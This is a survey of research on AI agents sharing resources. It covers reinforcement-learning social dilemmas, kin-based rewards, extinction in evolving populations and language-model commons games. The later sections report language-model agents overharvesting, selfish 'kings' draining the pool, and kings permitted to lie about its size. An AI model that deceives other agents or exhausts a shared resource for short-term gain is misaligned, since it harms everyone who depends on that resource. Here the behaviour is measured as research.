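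The beam created a second social dilemma. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam than by not using it, no matter how many others used it. But the average agent did best when seven of the agents didn't use it. Some policing of the stock helped the group, but individual incentives led to more policing than was best for the group.

An earlier study from the same laboratory, Google DeepMind, also linked aggression to scarcity. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained independent Q-learners to gather fruit, again letting them tag rivals, and varied how abundant the fruit was. According to *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a summary for general readers, the agents mostly left each other alone when fruit was plentiful and tagged more when it was scarce. In the apple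 game, though, aggression that began in scarcity spread to times of relative plenty as training continued, so someone who measured aggression only at the end might well miss that scarcity had started it.

### When all agents share one policy

Each of the agents described so far had its own network. Designers of large simulations often have all agents share one, because it then learns from every agent's experience. Hertz and colleagues warn that sharing a network can change how to interpret the results.

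Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested how sharing a policy affects cooperation. They placed 900 agents on a 30 by 30 grid whose edges wrap around, and each agent repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbors. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 1 + D and the cooperator earns −D, with D varied from 0.10 to 0.40. Each agent sees only its own last move and those of its neighbors. The model has no resource stock and no deaths, so "collapse" here means a fall in the share of cooperative moves.

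The temperature, τ, controls exploration. An agent chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), so a high temperature makes its choices nearly random and a low one makes it stick to the action with the higher Q-value. The temperature fell steadily over 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee then turned learning off, set the temperature to 0.10 and measured cooperation for another 5,000 steps. They ran each configuration with 30 random seeds.

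Agents that explored more during training cooperated less afterwards. Larger values of D also reduced cooperation, and the two together reduced it more than either alone. Agents that explored little cooperated even when the payoffs clearly favored defection.

The payoffs are probably part of the reason. Against a neighbor that moves at random, defecting always earns exactly D more than cooperating. Cooperating can earn more only if neighbors respond to it later, and neighbors that are still exploring heavily hardly respond to anything. Weng and Lee consider the shared network a more important factor. It has to learn from 900 agents in different local situations, and four cooperating neighbors may indicate lasting cooperation at one stage of training but be a coincidence at another.

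They ruled out several other explanations. The gap between the estimated values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero, and the estimates did not diverge as they sometimes do in unstable training. Cooperation still declined with exploration when they changed the size of the network, the memory of past experience, the discount factor, the loss function or the optimizer, and also in populations of 1,600 and 2,500. The payoffs alone cannot explain the decline, since it occurred even when D stayed at 0.25. Impatience cannot explain it either, because the standard discount factor in these runs was 0.99.

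Two interventions directly tested the role of the shared network. In the first, Weng and Lee randomly split the agents into ten groups, each with its own network. Cooperation then fell less as exploration increased, but it started much lower. Their threshold for sustained cooperation was 55 percent with one shared network but only 15 percent with ten. Because cooperation was uncommon with separate networks, the result only weakly supports the idea that sharing was the main problem.

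The second intervention is more convincing. Weng and Lee told the agents both the current temperature and how far training had progressed. Cooperation then stayed steady or rose slightly as exploration increased. Either piece of information alone helped only over part of the range. The agents seemed to do better once they could tell whether their neighbors' moves were likely to be noise.

In the paper's results, agents on random networks behaved almost exactly like those on the grid, despite the abstract's claim that random networks eliminate cooperation. Cooperation was low at every level of exploration only on small-world networks, which combine mostly local links with a few long-distance ones.

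The evidence that the damage lies in what the agents learned is also incomplete. Weng and Lee report a check in which the agents supposedly always chose the action with the higher estimated value, but they ran it at a temperature of 1, which makes choices more random. If two actions' estimated values differ by 0.5, an agent picks the better one 99 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.10, but only 62 percent of the time at 1. Even at the main test's temperature of 0.10, that rate would fall to 62 percent if the values differed by only 0.05. Some of the measured decline could therefore come from random choices during evaluation. A test at a temperature near zero would settle whether it does.

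Exploration would probably do more damage in a shared fishery than in this grid game, because one agent experimenting with a large catch can end the harvest for everyone. An experimental defection on the grid only takes away part of four neighbors' payoffs for one round.

### Learning under the risk of collapse

Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, studied a model simple enough to analyze almost completely. Two agents share an environment that is either prosperous or degraded. While it is prosperous, two cooperators earn 1 each per step, two defectors earn 0, and a lone defector earns 3 while the cooperator loses 2. Each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the environment collapses at that step. In the degraded state, both agents lose 5 per step whatever they do. The chance of recovery is 1 percent per step, so a collapse lasts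 100 steps on average.

The outcome depended on how patient the agents were, as measured by their discount factor. Below about 0.7, they always ended in mutual defection, and above about 0.85, they always ended in mutual cooperation. Between those values, the outcome also depended on how often each agent cooperated at the start. At 0.75, for example, when one agent began by cooperating 95 percent of the time, the pair reached full cooperation if the other's initial rate was above about 16.5 percent and full defection if it was lower.

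One can find where cooperation starts to pay with a short calculation. Against a cooperator, a defector earns 3 with probability 0.9 and loses 5 with probability 0.1, which averages 2.2, or 1.2 more than cooperating. But it also runs an extra 10 percent risk of replacing a future worth 1 per step with one worth −5 per step. If recovery never happened, cooperation would pay when

0.1 × 6γ/(1 − γ) > 1.2,

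that is, when γ is above 2/3. Allowing for recovery raises this only to about 0.67.

An agent whose partner defects needs more patience to cooperate. Cooperating then reduces its reward by 1.3 per step, and the prosperous state it protects is worth less because the partner keeps exploiting it. Barfuss (2024), in *Dynamic Interactions*, derives formulas for both thresholds, calling the first "greed" and the second "fear". With the numbers above, the second is about 0.91. Between 0.67 and 0.91, therefore, either mutual cooperation or mutual defection can sustain itself, and the agents face a coordination problem. Stability alone did not determine which outcome they learned. Just above 0.67 they still ended in defection, and between 0.85 and 0.91 they escaped it, although it could in theory have lasted.

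The outcome also depends on the agents' history. Barfuss and colleagues slowly raised the discount factor while the agents kept learning, and the pair switched from defection to cooperation at about 0.83. When the researchers lowered it again, cooperation lasted until about 0.7. Existing cooperation can therefore survive under conditions in which it would not have arisen. Learning also slows near the boundary between the two outcomes. Two nearly identical pairs of agents appeared to have settled after about 180 steps and stayed there for more than 200 more, then moved to opposite extremes. Researchers who stop training when behavior looks stable could easily record the wrong result.

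Cooperation requires far more patience when the threat is slower. *Dynamic Interactions* also applies the model to global sustainability, where collapse takes about 50 years of business as usual and recovery takes about 10,000. If the yearly loss after a collapse is again 5, the two thresholds rise to about 0.97 and 0.995 per year. Agents would then have to look roughly 33 years ahead for cooperation to be able to sustain itself, and roughly 190 years ahead for defection to stop being self-sustaining. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), the study behind this model, also found conditions in which even strong concern for the future does not remove the dilemma.

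These learning equations replace chance with averages, as if each agent had unlimited experience between changes in behavior. Real learners have only small samples, and Barfuss and colleagues cite work in which the resulting randomness helped agents learn to cooperate. This does not necessarily contradict Weng and Lee, whose agents shared a network and explored at a rate set from outside. Randomness can help or hinder cooperation, depending on where it enters the learning process.

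The analysis also excludes states from which the environment can never recover, such as extinction. Making the collapse permanent would barely change the incentives, moving the thresholds only to about 0.667 and 0.903. It would affect learning much more, because an agent that dies in the collapse cannot use the experience. The lesson is lost unless the program restarts the world or, where agents reproduce, survivors elsewhere pass on better behavior.

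### Unfamiliar partners

All of these agents learned alongside the partners they were later tested with. This can hide a weakness, because Q-learning corrects only the estimates for situations an agent has experienced. Suppose five agents have learned to take 10 fish each, and a new agent that always takes 20 replaces one of them. After the first month the lake holds 80 fish. If the other four had nearly always trained with a full lake, their estimates for a stock of 80 would be little better than guesses.

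The four regulars could still save the fish by cutting back to 2.5 each for one month. The lake would refill, and they could then take 7.5 each a month indefinitely, even if the stranger went on taking 20. If they stayed at 10, the lake would be empty in the third month. By the fourth month, they would have caught more in total by cutting back. But cutting back would also reward the free-rider, and their training would not have prepared them to weigh that against the larger catch.

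*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces more than 80 scenarios that test how trained agents handle situations they have not met before, including social dilemmas and resource-sharing problems. Because other agents are part of an agent's surroundings, the designers could create new situations by training new partners with reinforcement learning instead of writing each situation by hand.

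Hertz and colleagues describe a game called Clean Up, in which apples grow more slowly as pollution builds up in a river, and an agent that is cleaning the river is not collecting apples. A group can manage by taking turns, or by giving each agent its own stretch of river and the apples beside it. Both arrangements work among agents that learned them together. But if a newcomer used to taking turns joins a group that divides the river by territory, it could leave part of the river dirty even though it is willing to clean.

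Agents that score well with familiar partners may therefore have learned to conserve a resource, or only to fit in with one another. *SocialJax* (2025) provides a newer test suite for sequential social dilemmas, the class of games that includes both the fruit and apple games. The most informative comparison for studying collapse would keep the map and the regrowth rule the same and replace only the partners. If the stock ran out only with the new partners, neither the supply nor the trained agents' understanding of regrowth with familiar partners could explain the difference.

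## Reinforcement-learning populations with birth and death

When success leads to births, a population must learn to harvest less per head as it grows, or else stop growing. For example, the five fishers at the lake might have learned to take 10 fish each a month before a good catch lets one of them raise a sixth fisher. If the newcomer copies its parent, the group takes 60 fish a month and empties the lake in the third month, although nobody has become greedier. The six could keep the lake full by taking 8.3 fish each, enough to cover an upkeep of 8, but the lake could not support a seventh.

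In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier ran a growing population on a grid of 200 by 400 cells for a million steps without resetting it. Plants grew back faster near other plants. An agent that kept its energy high for long enough produced an offspring with a slightly mutated copy of its neural network. The population collapsed after several generations in three of the five runs, which Hamon and colleagues attribute to the exponential growth of both food and agents.

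In the run that Hamon and colleagues analyzed most closely, the agents nearly wiped out the plants, and a more restrained way of foraging then spread. Some agents stayed beside a patch and ate from it only now and then, while others traveled in straight lines and ate whatever they passed. The researchers also tested 50 of the evolved agents one at a time in small worlds, and nine ate less readily when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. When the agents could reproduce in the test world, each ate more on average after offspring appeared, though the group later slowed down again.

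### Learning and selection

The agents in that study could react to their surroundings, but their network weights stayed fixed for life. The population changed through selection, because some lineages left more offspring than others. Reinforcement learning instead changes the behavior of a living agent, and the two processes can favor opposite behaviors. An agent rewarded only for the food in its own store will learn that producing offspring reduces that store. If it learns to avoid reproducing entirely, its lineage ends when it dies.

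One remedy is to let selection act on the rewards. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), each agent inherits weights that determine how rewarding it finds food, its own actions and the things it senses. During its life it learns to maximize this reward, and it dies if its energy falls below zero. Inherited rewards spread if they lead agents to learn behavior that helps them survive and reproduce.

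In *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, Mintz and Fu (2024) control the balance between learning and selection with the death rate r. Their agents use Q-learning in a public goods game. In each round, every agent dies with probability r and is replaced by another agent's offspring, so an agent has 1/r rounds to learn on average. An agent's chance of becoming the parent is proportional to e^π, where π is its average payoff. An agent whose average payoff is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to reproduce.

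Replacing agents more often raised contributions at some exploration temperatures and made little difference at others. Selection could also change the temperature, which Weng and Lee had treated as an external parameter. Depending on the payoffs, selection raised it, lowered it or moved it towards an intermediate value.

High contributions in this model are weak evidence that selection favors cooperation, because they also occurred in a version without deaths. In that version, each contribution lowered the contributor's payoff by 1 and returned 0.9 to every member of the group, including the contributor, so an agent always did slightly better by not contributing. Agents with a high learning rate and little concern for the future still contributed about 85 percent of the time. A birth follows every death in the model, so the population size is constant and the population as a whole cannot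 disappear, although one type can.

When agents can be born and die, learning can protect a population or endanger it. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that learning by predators tends to stabilize simulated ecosystems, while learning by prey often makes population sizes fluctuate and sometimes causes collapse. *Decoding species coexistence* (2025) used Q-learning to guide the migration of three competing species, and the probability that one of them died out fell sharply. The species had finished learning before that test began, so the result reflects the value of learned behavior rather than of learning during a crisis.

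### Malthusian reinforcement learning

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that populations grow when incomes rise. *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2019) builds this idea into a training algorithm. The algorithm divides agents into species, each with one shared neural network, and spreads them over many copies of the same game, called islands. After each episode, it assigns more members of a species to the islands where that species earned the most reward.

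Let μᵢ be the share of a species that lives on island i, and φᵢ the average reward its members earned there. Each island has a weight wᵢ, and its share is

μᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ).

The algorithm then updates the weights by

w ← w + α Σᵢ ∇μᵢ (φᵢ − η log μᵢ)

where ∇μᵢ is the gradient of the share with respect to the weights and α sets the speed of change. If a species is split evenly between two islands and earns 10 on one and 6 on the other, the better island's weight rises by α and the other's falls by α. The term with η keeps some members on poor islands. If the rewards never changed, the shares would settle in proportion to exp(φᵢ/η), which is never zero. In practice the rewards do change, because newcomers crowd the better island.

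The total number of agents was fixed at 960, so growth on one island always meant decline elsewhere, which is why Leibo and colleagues compare the process to migration. No species can die out and no agent starves, so the method can be used to study crowding but not extinction.

In a game called Clamity, crowding helped agents discover new resources. The agents are clam larvae that swim until they settle permanently. Settling at once earns a modest reward, but settling at nutrient patches more than ten steps away earns a larger one. Agents that trained alone kept settling at once, and an extra reward for curiosity led them to the patches only occasionally. On crowded islands, clams whose shells touched earned nothing, so the larvae learned to spread out and some came across the patches. They still swam to the patches when Leibo and colleagues tested them alone. A fixed group of 32 also found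 the patches, but apparently less reliably, and later stopped going to them.

A second game, Allelopathy, has two kinds of shrub that suppress each other's growth. Agents earn more reward by eating only one kind, which clears space for the kind that other agents eat. Four species with separate networks earned more than a single species, both per agent and in total. The specialists benefit each other, but this is not cooperation, because each does what earns it the most reward.

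Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2026), in *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection*, looked for a similar division of labor in a colony whose members are born and die. An agent gains energy by moving more slowly than the average or by touching a richer agent, which automatically transfers energy to the poorer one. Individuals competed to reproduce, while selection between groups shaped the parts of the neural network that all members share. Agents continued to use both sources of energy. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that such groups can avoid the tragedy of the commons, but their model has no stock that grazing could exhaust, and the population cannot die out completely because a few agents are immortal.

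### Rewards for surviving genes

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, tried to remove the conflict between learning and selection by rewarding agents directly for the survival of their genes. The kinship k(i, j) of two agents is the fraction of genes they share. At each step, a living agent i receives

rᵢ = Σⱼ k(i, j)

summed over all living agents, itself included. When it dies, it receives a final reward equal to the discounted sum of the same quantity over all later steps.

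With this final reward, an agent can sometimes get a higher total by dying sooner. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an old, infertile agent has three young relatives genetically identical to it. If it lives for three more steps and the three relatives survive permanently, its total reward is about 33. If it lets them eat its body now, and the food allows them to raise a fourth member at once, the family stays at four permanently and the total is 40.

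The training algorithm, E-VDN, approximates an agent's final reward by averaging its surviving relatives' estimates of future reward, weighted by kinship. Calculating the final reward exactly would require simulating the world long after each death.

Abrantes and colleagues trained agents in a grid world that began with five founders, each with a different gene that it passed on unchanged. Agents needed food at every step and could take half of another agent's food by killing it. Training went through four eras. In the first, agents learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. In the second, they learned to gather enough food to reproduce, and violence within families peaked. In the third, they began to spare relatives, and lifespans peaked. In the fourth, old infertile agents let the young eat them, which shortened the average life but increased the population.

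Abrantes and colleagues also trained families with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that samples many sets of network weights and shifts its sampling towards those that perform best. They then put the two best families from each method into the same world. Over 90 episodes, the E-VDN families consistently and quickly drove the CMA-ES families to extinction.

The losing families had come to harvest by moving across the world in a diagonal line, so that each member stepped only onto tiles where the food had fully grown back. This worked well for a family that had the world to itself, but not against rivals.

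This contest is poor evidence about kin rewards, however. Abrantes and colleagues had selected the CMA-ES families for family size, so both kinds of family had much the same goal and differed mainly in how they had been trained. CMA-ES was also not designed for settings where the other agents keep changing. The losers may have starved, as in competitive exclusion, or died in attacks. The result is no evidence that they died because they failed to cooperate with relatives.

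*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) proposes three rewards of this kind. Let h(i, j) be the genetic similarity of agents i and j, calculated the same way as kinship above.

- The longevity reward is the sum of h over all distinct genotypes alive, so any number of identical copies counts once.
- The combined reward is the sum of h over all living agents, so every copy counts.
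- The replication reward is the change in that second sum since the previous step, so births add to it and deaths subtract from it.

Suppose an agent's genotype has three living copies, and the world also contains two copies of a half-similar genotype. The agent gets a longevity reward of 1.5 and a combined reward of 4. If one copy of its own genotype dies, its longevity reward does not change, but its replication reward for that step is −1.

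The choice between them matters for collapse. Suppose a lineage can either grow to ten members for 20 steps and then die out, or stay at five members forever, and that no other lineage shares its genes. The discounted totals are:

| Reward and discount factor | Ten members for 20 steps, then none | Five members forever |
|---|---|---|
| Longevity, 0.9 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Combined, 0.9 | 87.8 | 50 |
| Longevity, 0.99 | 18.2 | 100 |
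| Combined, 0.99 | 182 | 500 |

Under the combined reward, boom and extinction is the better choice unless the discount factor, γ, is above about 0.966. Under the longevity reward, it is never better. The replication reward ranks the two options the same way as the combined reward because, over an infinite horizon, its discounted total equals the combined total multiplied by 1 − γ, minus the initial number of members. An agent rewarded for copies of its genes can therefore learn to overharvest if its discount factor is low enough.

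Rosseau and colleagues have not yet tried any of the three rewards in a world with births and deaths. They note that the combined reward corresponds to the one Abrantes and colleagues used.

### Why larger worlds lose fewer populations

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) measured extinction directly, in worlds of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells with more than 60,000 agents. The agents had no rewards and did not learn. Each kept the same neural network for life and passed a mutated copy to its offspring. A run ended after 2 million steps or when no agents were left.

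The main experiments take place on a beach. Agents need water, energy and biomass, the material from which they build offspring. The total amount of biomass never changes, and biomass moves only when an agent carries it. Most agents live in the sea, but some stray onto land, cannot find their way back and die there, leaving their biomass behind. In one run on a 256 by 256 grid, nearly all the biomass was on land after 125,000 steps, and the last agent died around step 185,000.

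Agents with a compass did better. In many runs they evolved the ability to walk inland, collect the stranded biomass and return to the sea. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining. The table gives the results of the first experiment, which had four runs for each combination.

| Grid size | Extinct with a compass | Extinct without a compass |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 by 1,024 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 by 512 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4, after 280,000 to 1,085,000 steps |
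| 256 by 256 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4, after 110,000 to 185,000 steps |
| 128 by 128 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4, after 55,000 to 90,000 steps |
| 64 by 64 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4, after at most 45,000 steps |

Bejjani and colleagues then ran 64 worlds of 512 by 512 and 128 worlds of 128 by 128, half of each with a compass. The population died out in 135 of the 192 worlds. They fitted a Cox model, which compares extinction rates between groups and allows for runs that ended before the population died out. The extinction rate in the larger worlds was about 4 percent of the rate in the smaller ones (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 7 percent). The rate in worlds with a compass was about 3 percent of the rate in worlds without one.

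The 4 percent refers to the risk of dying out at any given moment among populations still alive, so it doesn't mean that only 4 percent as many populations died out by the end. As the table shows, a population without a compass could last ten times as long in the larger world and still die out.

Little of this has to do with cooperation. Agents on the beach could not attack one another. An agent that gets lost and dies there leaves fewer resources in the sea for everyone, but it gains nothing by getting lost, so there is no social dilemma. The most direct remedy was better navigation.

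Violence did affect population size in another set of worlds, which consisted only of ocean. When Bejjani and colleagues halved the strength of attacks, so that a single hit no longer killed, agents attacked less often and the population grew. This experiment comes closer to testing how agents' treatment of each other affects their numbers, although it measured population size and not extinction.

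It is hard to say whether the larger beaches helped because they held more agents or because they offered more space. The starting number of agents made no clear difference. Populations that began with 128 or 8,192 agents on a 256 by 256 beach reached similar sizes within 50,000 steps, because the resources could support only so many. But a larger grid supports more agents throughout the run, so these experiments never varied space and lasting population size separately. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that larger populations are less likely to die out by chance and produce more mutations, some of which lead to mining. They add that useful mutations take longer to spread across a large world, which preserves variety.

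They also checked whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones. They divided the same total area and number of starting agents into 4 large worlds, 16 medium or 64 small. With a compass, every large population survived and learned to mine over the generations, while many small ones died out.

This rules out simple averaging, but a larger world may still protect a population mainly by giving it several chances to survive, even if the agents behave no better. A 512 by 512 world has the area of 16 small ones, and its population dies out only if the agents fail everywhere. If each small area independently had a 50 percent chance of failing, all 16 would fail about once in 65,000 runs, and survivors from one area could resettle the others. If failure is nearly certain everywhere, as it was without a compass, the extra chances help much less.

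### Whether shared genes solve cooperation

Kinship-aligned multi-agent reinforcement learning is a proposed research program that rests on the bold claim that coordination failures in human societies have a single underlying cause, which is that people do not share the same genes. Clonal ants and the cells of a body do share their genes, and they work together with little trouble. Researchers would train agents to preserve their genes, let coordination failures arise, and look for the smallest change to the agents or their world that prevents each failure. Example questions include whether agents could learn to stop polluting air that they all breathe, and what would change if they could communicate in public or in private.

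Hamilton's rule is the simplest argument that kin-weighted rewards can lead agents to cooperate. If cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, and the agent's reward includes the partner's payoff with weight h, then cooperation raises the agent's reward when hb is greater than c. Rosseau and colleagues tested this with 64 Q-learners, one for each combination of six genes that each had two variants. Each agent learned separately how to treat each of the others in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agents came to cooperate with those whose similarity to them exceeded c/b. Without the kin-weighted reward, they all defected.

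Since the rule follows from the reward, the experiment mostly confirms that the agents learned what the reward favored. The similarity measure also counts strangers as related, because two random genotypes match at half of their genes on average. An agent therefore cooperates with a typical stranger whenever b is more than twice c. Biologists instead measure relatedness against the population average, so a typical stranger's relatedness is zero.

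*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that kinship can lead to cooperation, because its agents received no reward for helping relatives. Agents could give up food to feed a neighbor, and their behavior changed only through mutation and selection. Parents fed their offspring more, and more selectively, in worlds where young agents had trouble surviving alone. This link between need and feeding weakened considerably when offspring appeared at random places instead of beside their parents, and weakened less when parents couldn't tell which agents were their offspring.

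In Kochocki's model, sharing among relatives let populations persist on less food. But helping relatives is a different task from protecting a stock that several families use.

At the five-fisher lake, taking one extra fish this month means losing two next month. A selfish agent takes it because its own share of that loss is only 0.4 fish. If all five fishers are clones that value each other's catch as their own, they leave the fish because together they would gain one and lose two. If the fishers instead belong to two unrelated families, one of three and one of two, the larger family would lose 1.2 fish and should hold back if it is patient enough. The smaller family would lose only 0.8 and does better by taking the extra fish.

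On this calculation, loyalty to kin keeps a family from overfishing the lake only if the family includes more than half of the fishers, and it does not restrain anyone outside that family. With many small families, the dilemma remains, but between families instead of individuals. A modest similarity between families would change this. The family of two would hold back if it valued the other family's fish at more than a sixth of its own.

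Kin rewards can also make conflict worse. In the world of Abrantes and colleagues, the death of an unrelated agent does not reduce a family's reward and leaves it more food. Rosseau and colleagues expect scarcity to turn even partial relatives into rivals, because food given to a distant relative is no longer available for a closer one. In their example, agents of type A share 60 percent of their genes with both B and C, while B and C share only 20 percent with each other. If resources became so scarce that only agents with more than half their genes in common cooperated, B and C would fight while A remained on good terms with both. A might mediate or join one side to eliminate the other. They have not yet tested this prediction.

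Violence within families peaked among agents with identical genes, and therefore identical interests. It declined only after they learned to use the kinship information that the program gave them about every agent in view. Agents that share a goal have no reason to exploit each other, but they still have to find out who their relatives are and what helps them.

There are few results on the program's larger questions. The proposal describes a training method and a working environment in which lineages either learn to cooperate or die out, but it reports no findings on pollution or communication. Rosseau and colleagues plan to move to Neural MMO, a survival game with limited food and water, where agents could reproduce and fight. *Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula*, an earlier paper on the same kind of reward, also studied two network games. The software engineer David Bloomin has described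 a related project that shares rewards between agents, as in kin selection. He presents its benefits for cooperation as a hoped-for result.

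## Language-model agents managing a shared resource

Unlike a reinforcement-learning agent, a language-model agent usually gets only one attempt at managing a shared resource, but it can read the rules beforehand and often talk to the other agents between harvests. If the group still depletes the resource, the agents may have misjudged how it would respond to harvesting, understood the effect but taken too much anyway, or failed to agree on a limit. The resource may also have been too small to support them all.

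### GovSim and the models of 2024

GovSim, the 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues, applies the arithmetic of the five-fisher lake to three scenarios. The agents catch fish in a lake, graze sheep on a pasture, or run factories that pollute a river. Each month, every agent decides privately how much to take. The program carries out all the harvests at once and reveals who took what. The agents then discuss the results. A stock that falls below 5 units never recovers. A run lasts at most 12 months. Each model had five runs of each scenario, or 15 in all.

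GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3 percent). Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7 percent of runs and GPT-4 Turbo in 40 percent, while most of the others never did. Small models such as Llama-3-8B used up the resource in the first month of every run.

In some games, a group can destroy a shared resource in one round, without first seeing the stock fall. The resource game in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also has this danger, because a single round of overharvesting by everyone permanently destroys a full stock. Agents in such games have to foresee the collapse to avoid it.

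Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the GovSim failures to poor foresight. They gave each model four sets of 150 problems about the resource. Models that more often chose a sustainable harvest when acting alone also sustained the resource longer in the full game. This score accounted for 92 percent of the variation in survival time, but the correlation is only suggestive because stronger models tend to be better at most things. Even the best models chose a sustainable harvest in at most 30 percent of these problems, so discussion must have contributed a good deal to their success. Among the four most successful models, communication cut overuse by about 21 percent. In most conversations, the agents settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one.

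More direct evidence comes from a change to the prompt. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. This drew on what moral philosophers call universalization, judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. The resource then lasted four months longer on average. However, the sentence included the actual limit, calculated from the current stock, so the agents received the answer to a calculation along with the moral prompt. Poor forecasting before the change would therefore explain the improvement at least as well as a lack of moral reasoning would.

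### Models that know the limit and still exceed it

Forecasting is a less convincing explanation for more recent models. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested eleven models in a game where four copies of one model share a pool of 120 dollars. Whatever they leave doubles each round, to a maximum of 120 dollars, and the pool collapses if less than 12 dollars remains. In the basic version, all four choose at once and may take up to 30 dollars each. In the other versions, one agent chooses last, after seeing what the rest took. This agent is either a "boss", who has the same 30-dollar limit as the others, or a "king", who can take everything left. In the harshest version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and may lie about it.

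The table gives results for six of the models. Each entry is the percentage of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Four equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

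The high scores among equals are weak evidence that models have overcome the problem. GPT-4o, which failed in almost half of its GovSim runs, has a perfect score here. Borah's payoff rule makes restraint easier, because an agent earns a third of the dollars it takes plus a quarter of all the dollars left in the pool. Taking another 3 dollars earns the agent 1 dollar but immediately costs it 0.75, for a net gain of only 0.25. In GovSim, a fish left in the water brings no benefit until the following month.

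Borah also tested the six models on the reasoning skills the game requires, with 50 questions per skill. All six nearly always predicted the size of the next pool correctly. When asked to choose between a large immediate harvest and a sustainable strategy that earned more in total, they chose the sustainable one 92 to 96 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable harvest on all 50 questions about the current round, yet when it was king in the game, the pool ran out within a round or two.

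The GPT-4o-mini kings took 96 percent of what was left in an average round. Selfishness alone doesn't explain that, because a king can earn more over the whole game by taking less. Suppose each of the three other agents takes 15 dollars, leaving 75. A king that takes all 75 earns 25 and ends the game, while a king that takes 15 earns 20 in every round, or 240 over 12 rounds. The GPT-4o-mini kings were therefore short-sighted as well as greedy. In the GPT-4o and o3 runs that lasted to the end, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share, as a selfish but far-sighted agent would.

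Agents also acted short-sightedly in a simulation without a king. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of one model shared a store of electricity that refilled fastest when it was half full. Each agent needed 10 kilowatt-hours a night and had 7.25 of its own, so the group needed 11 from the store. The researchers set the store's peak refill at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kilowatt-hours per round. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept the store healthy when the peak was at least 11 and ran it down when the peak was lower.

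In the scarcest setting, the agents' requests over the first 12 rounds averaged about 11.1 kilowatt-hours, or 1.21 times the peak refill rate. This was almost exactly what they would have needed in times of plenty. To hold the store at its starting level, each agent would have had to give up a little under half a kilowatt-hour of its nightly 10, ignoring wear on the store.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a planner acting for the whole group could have kept the store from falling below half of its capacity. Selfish agents with a discount factor of 0.95 per round would also have done so. With a factor of 0.90, they would have drained the store at least as much as the models did, which suggests that the models behaved like impatient agents.

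However, the design may have encouraged this impatience. The agents could not talk to each other, and their prompts described only the present state, so they had no record of the store's decline. They could also fall back on the public grid, though this was costly, and none of them could die.

### Selfish agents in the group

A selfish minority could ruin a resource even if everyone else understands it. Piatti and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o by adding a fifth agent after four had managed the resource for three months. The newcomer had instructions to maximize its own profit and not to care about the others, and it knew nothing of their agreements. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, a difference of only three runs out of 15, but the average survival time also fell, from 9.3 to 6.6 months, and the harvest per agent nearly halved. In one run that went well, the newcomer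 took a large catch in its first month and then cut back after the others talked to it.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tested groups in which none, half or all of the agents were selfish. An altruistic agent started with a belief such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and a selfish one with a belief such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". The researchers did not tell the agents how their choices affected their payoffs. Each agent chose how much effort to put into fishing, ate a fixed amount per round, and starved if its savings ran out. It could also punish others at a loss to itself, see how some of them were doing, and vote on a shared norm.

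In a simulated lake where fish bred slowly, the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer if they started out altruistic, while smaller models collapsed early however they started out. Where fish bred quickly, smaller models often lasted longer if they started out selfish, because altruists sometimes caught too little to eat even though the stock could have supplied more.

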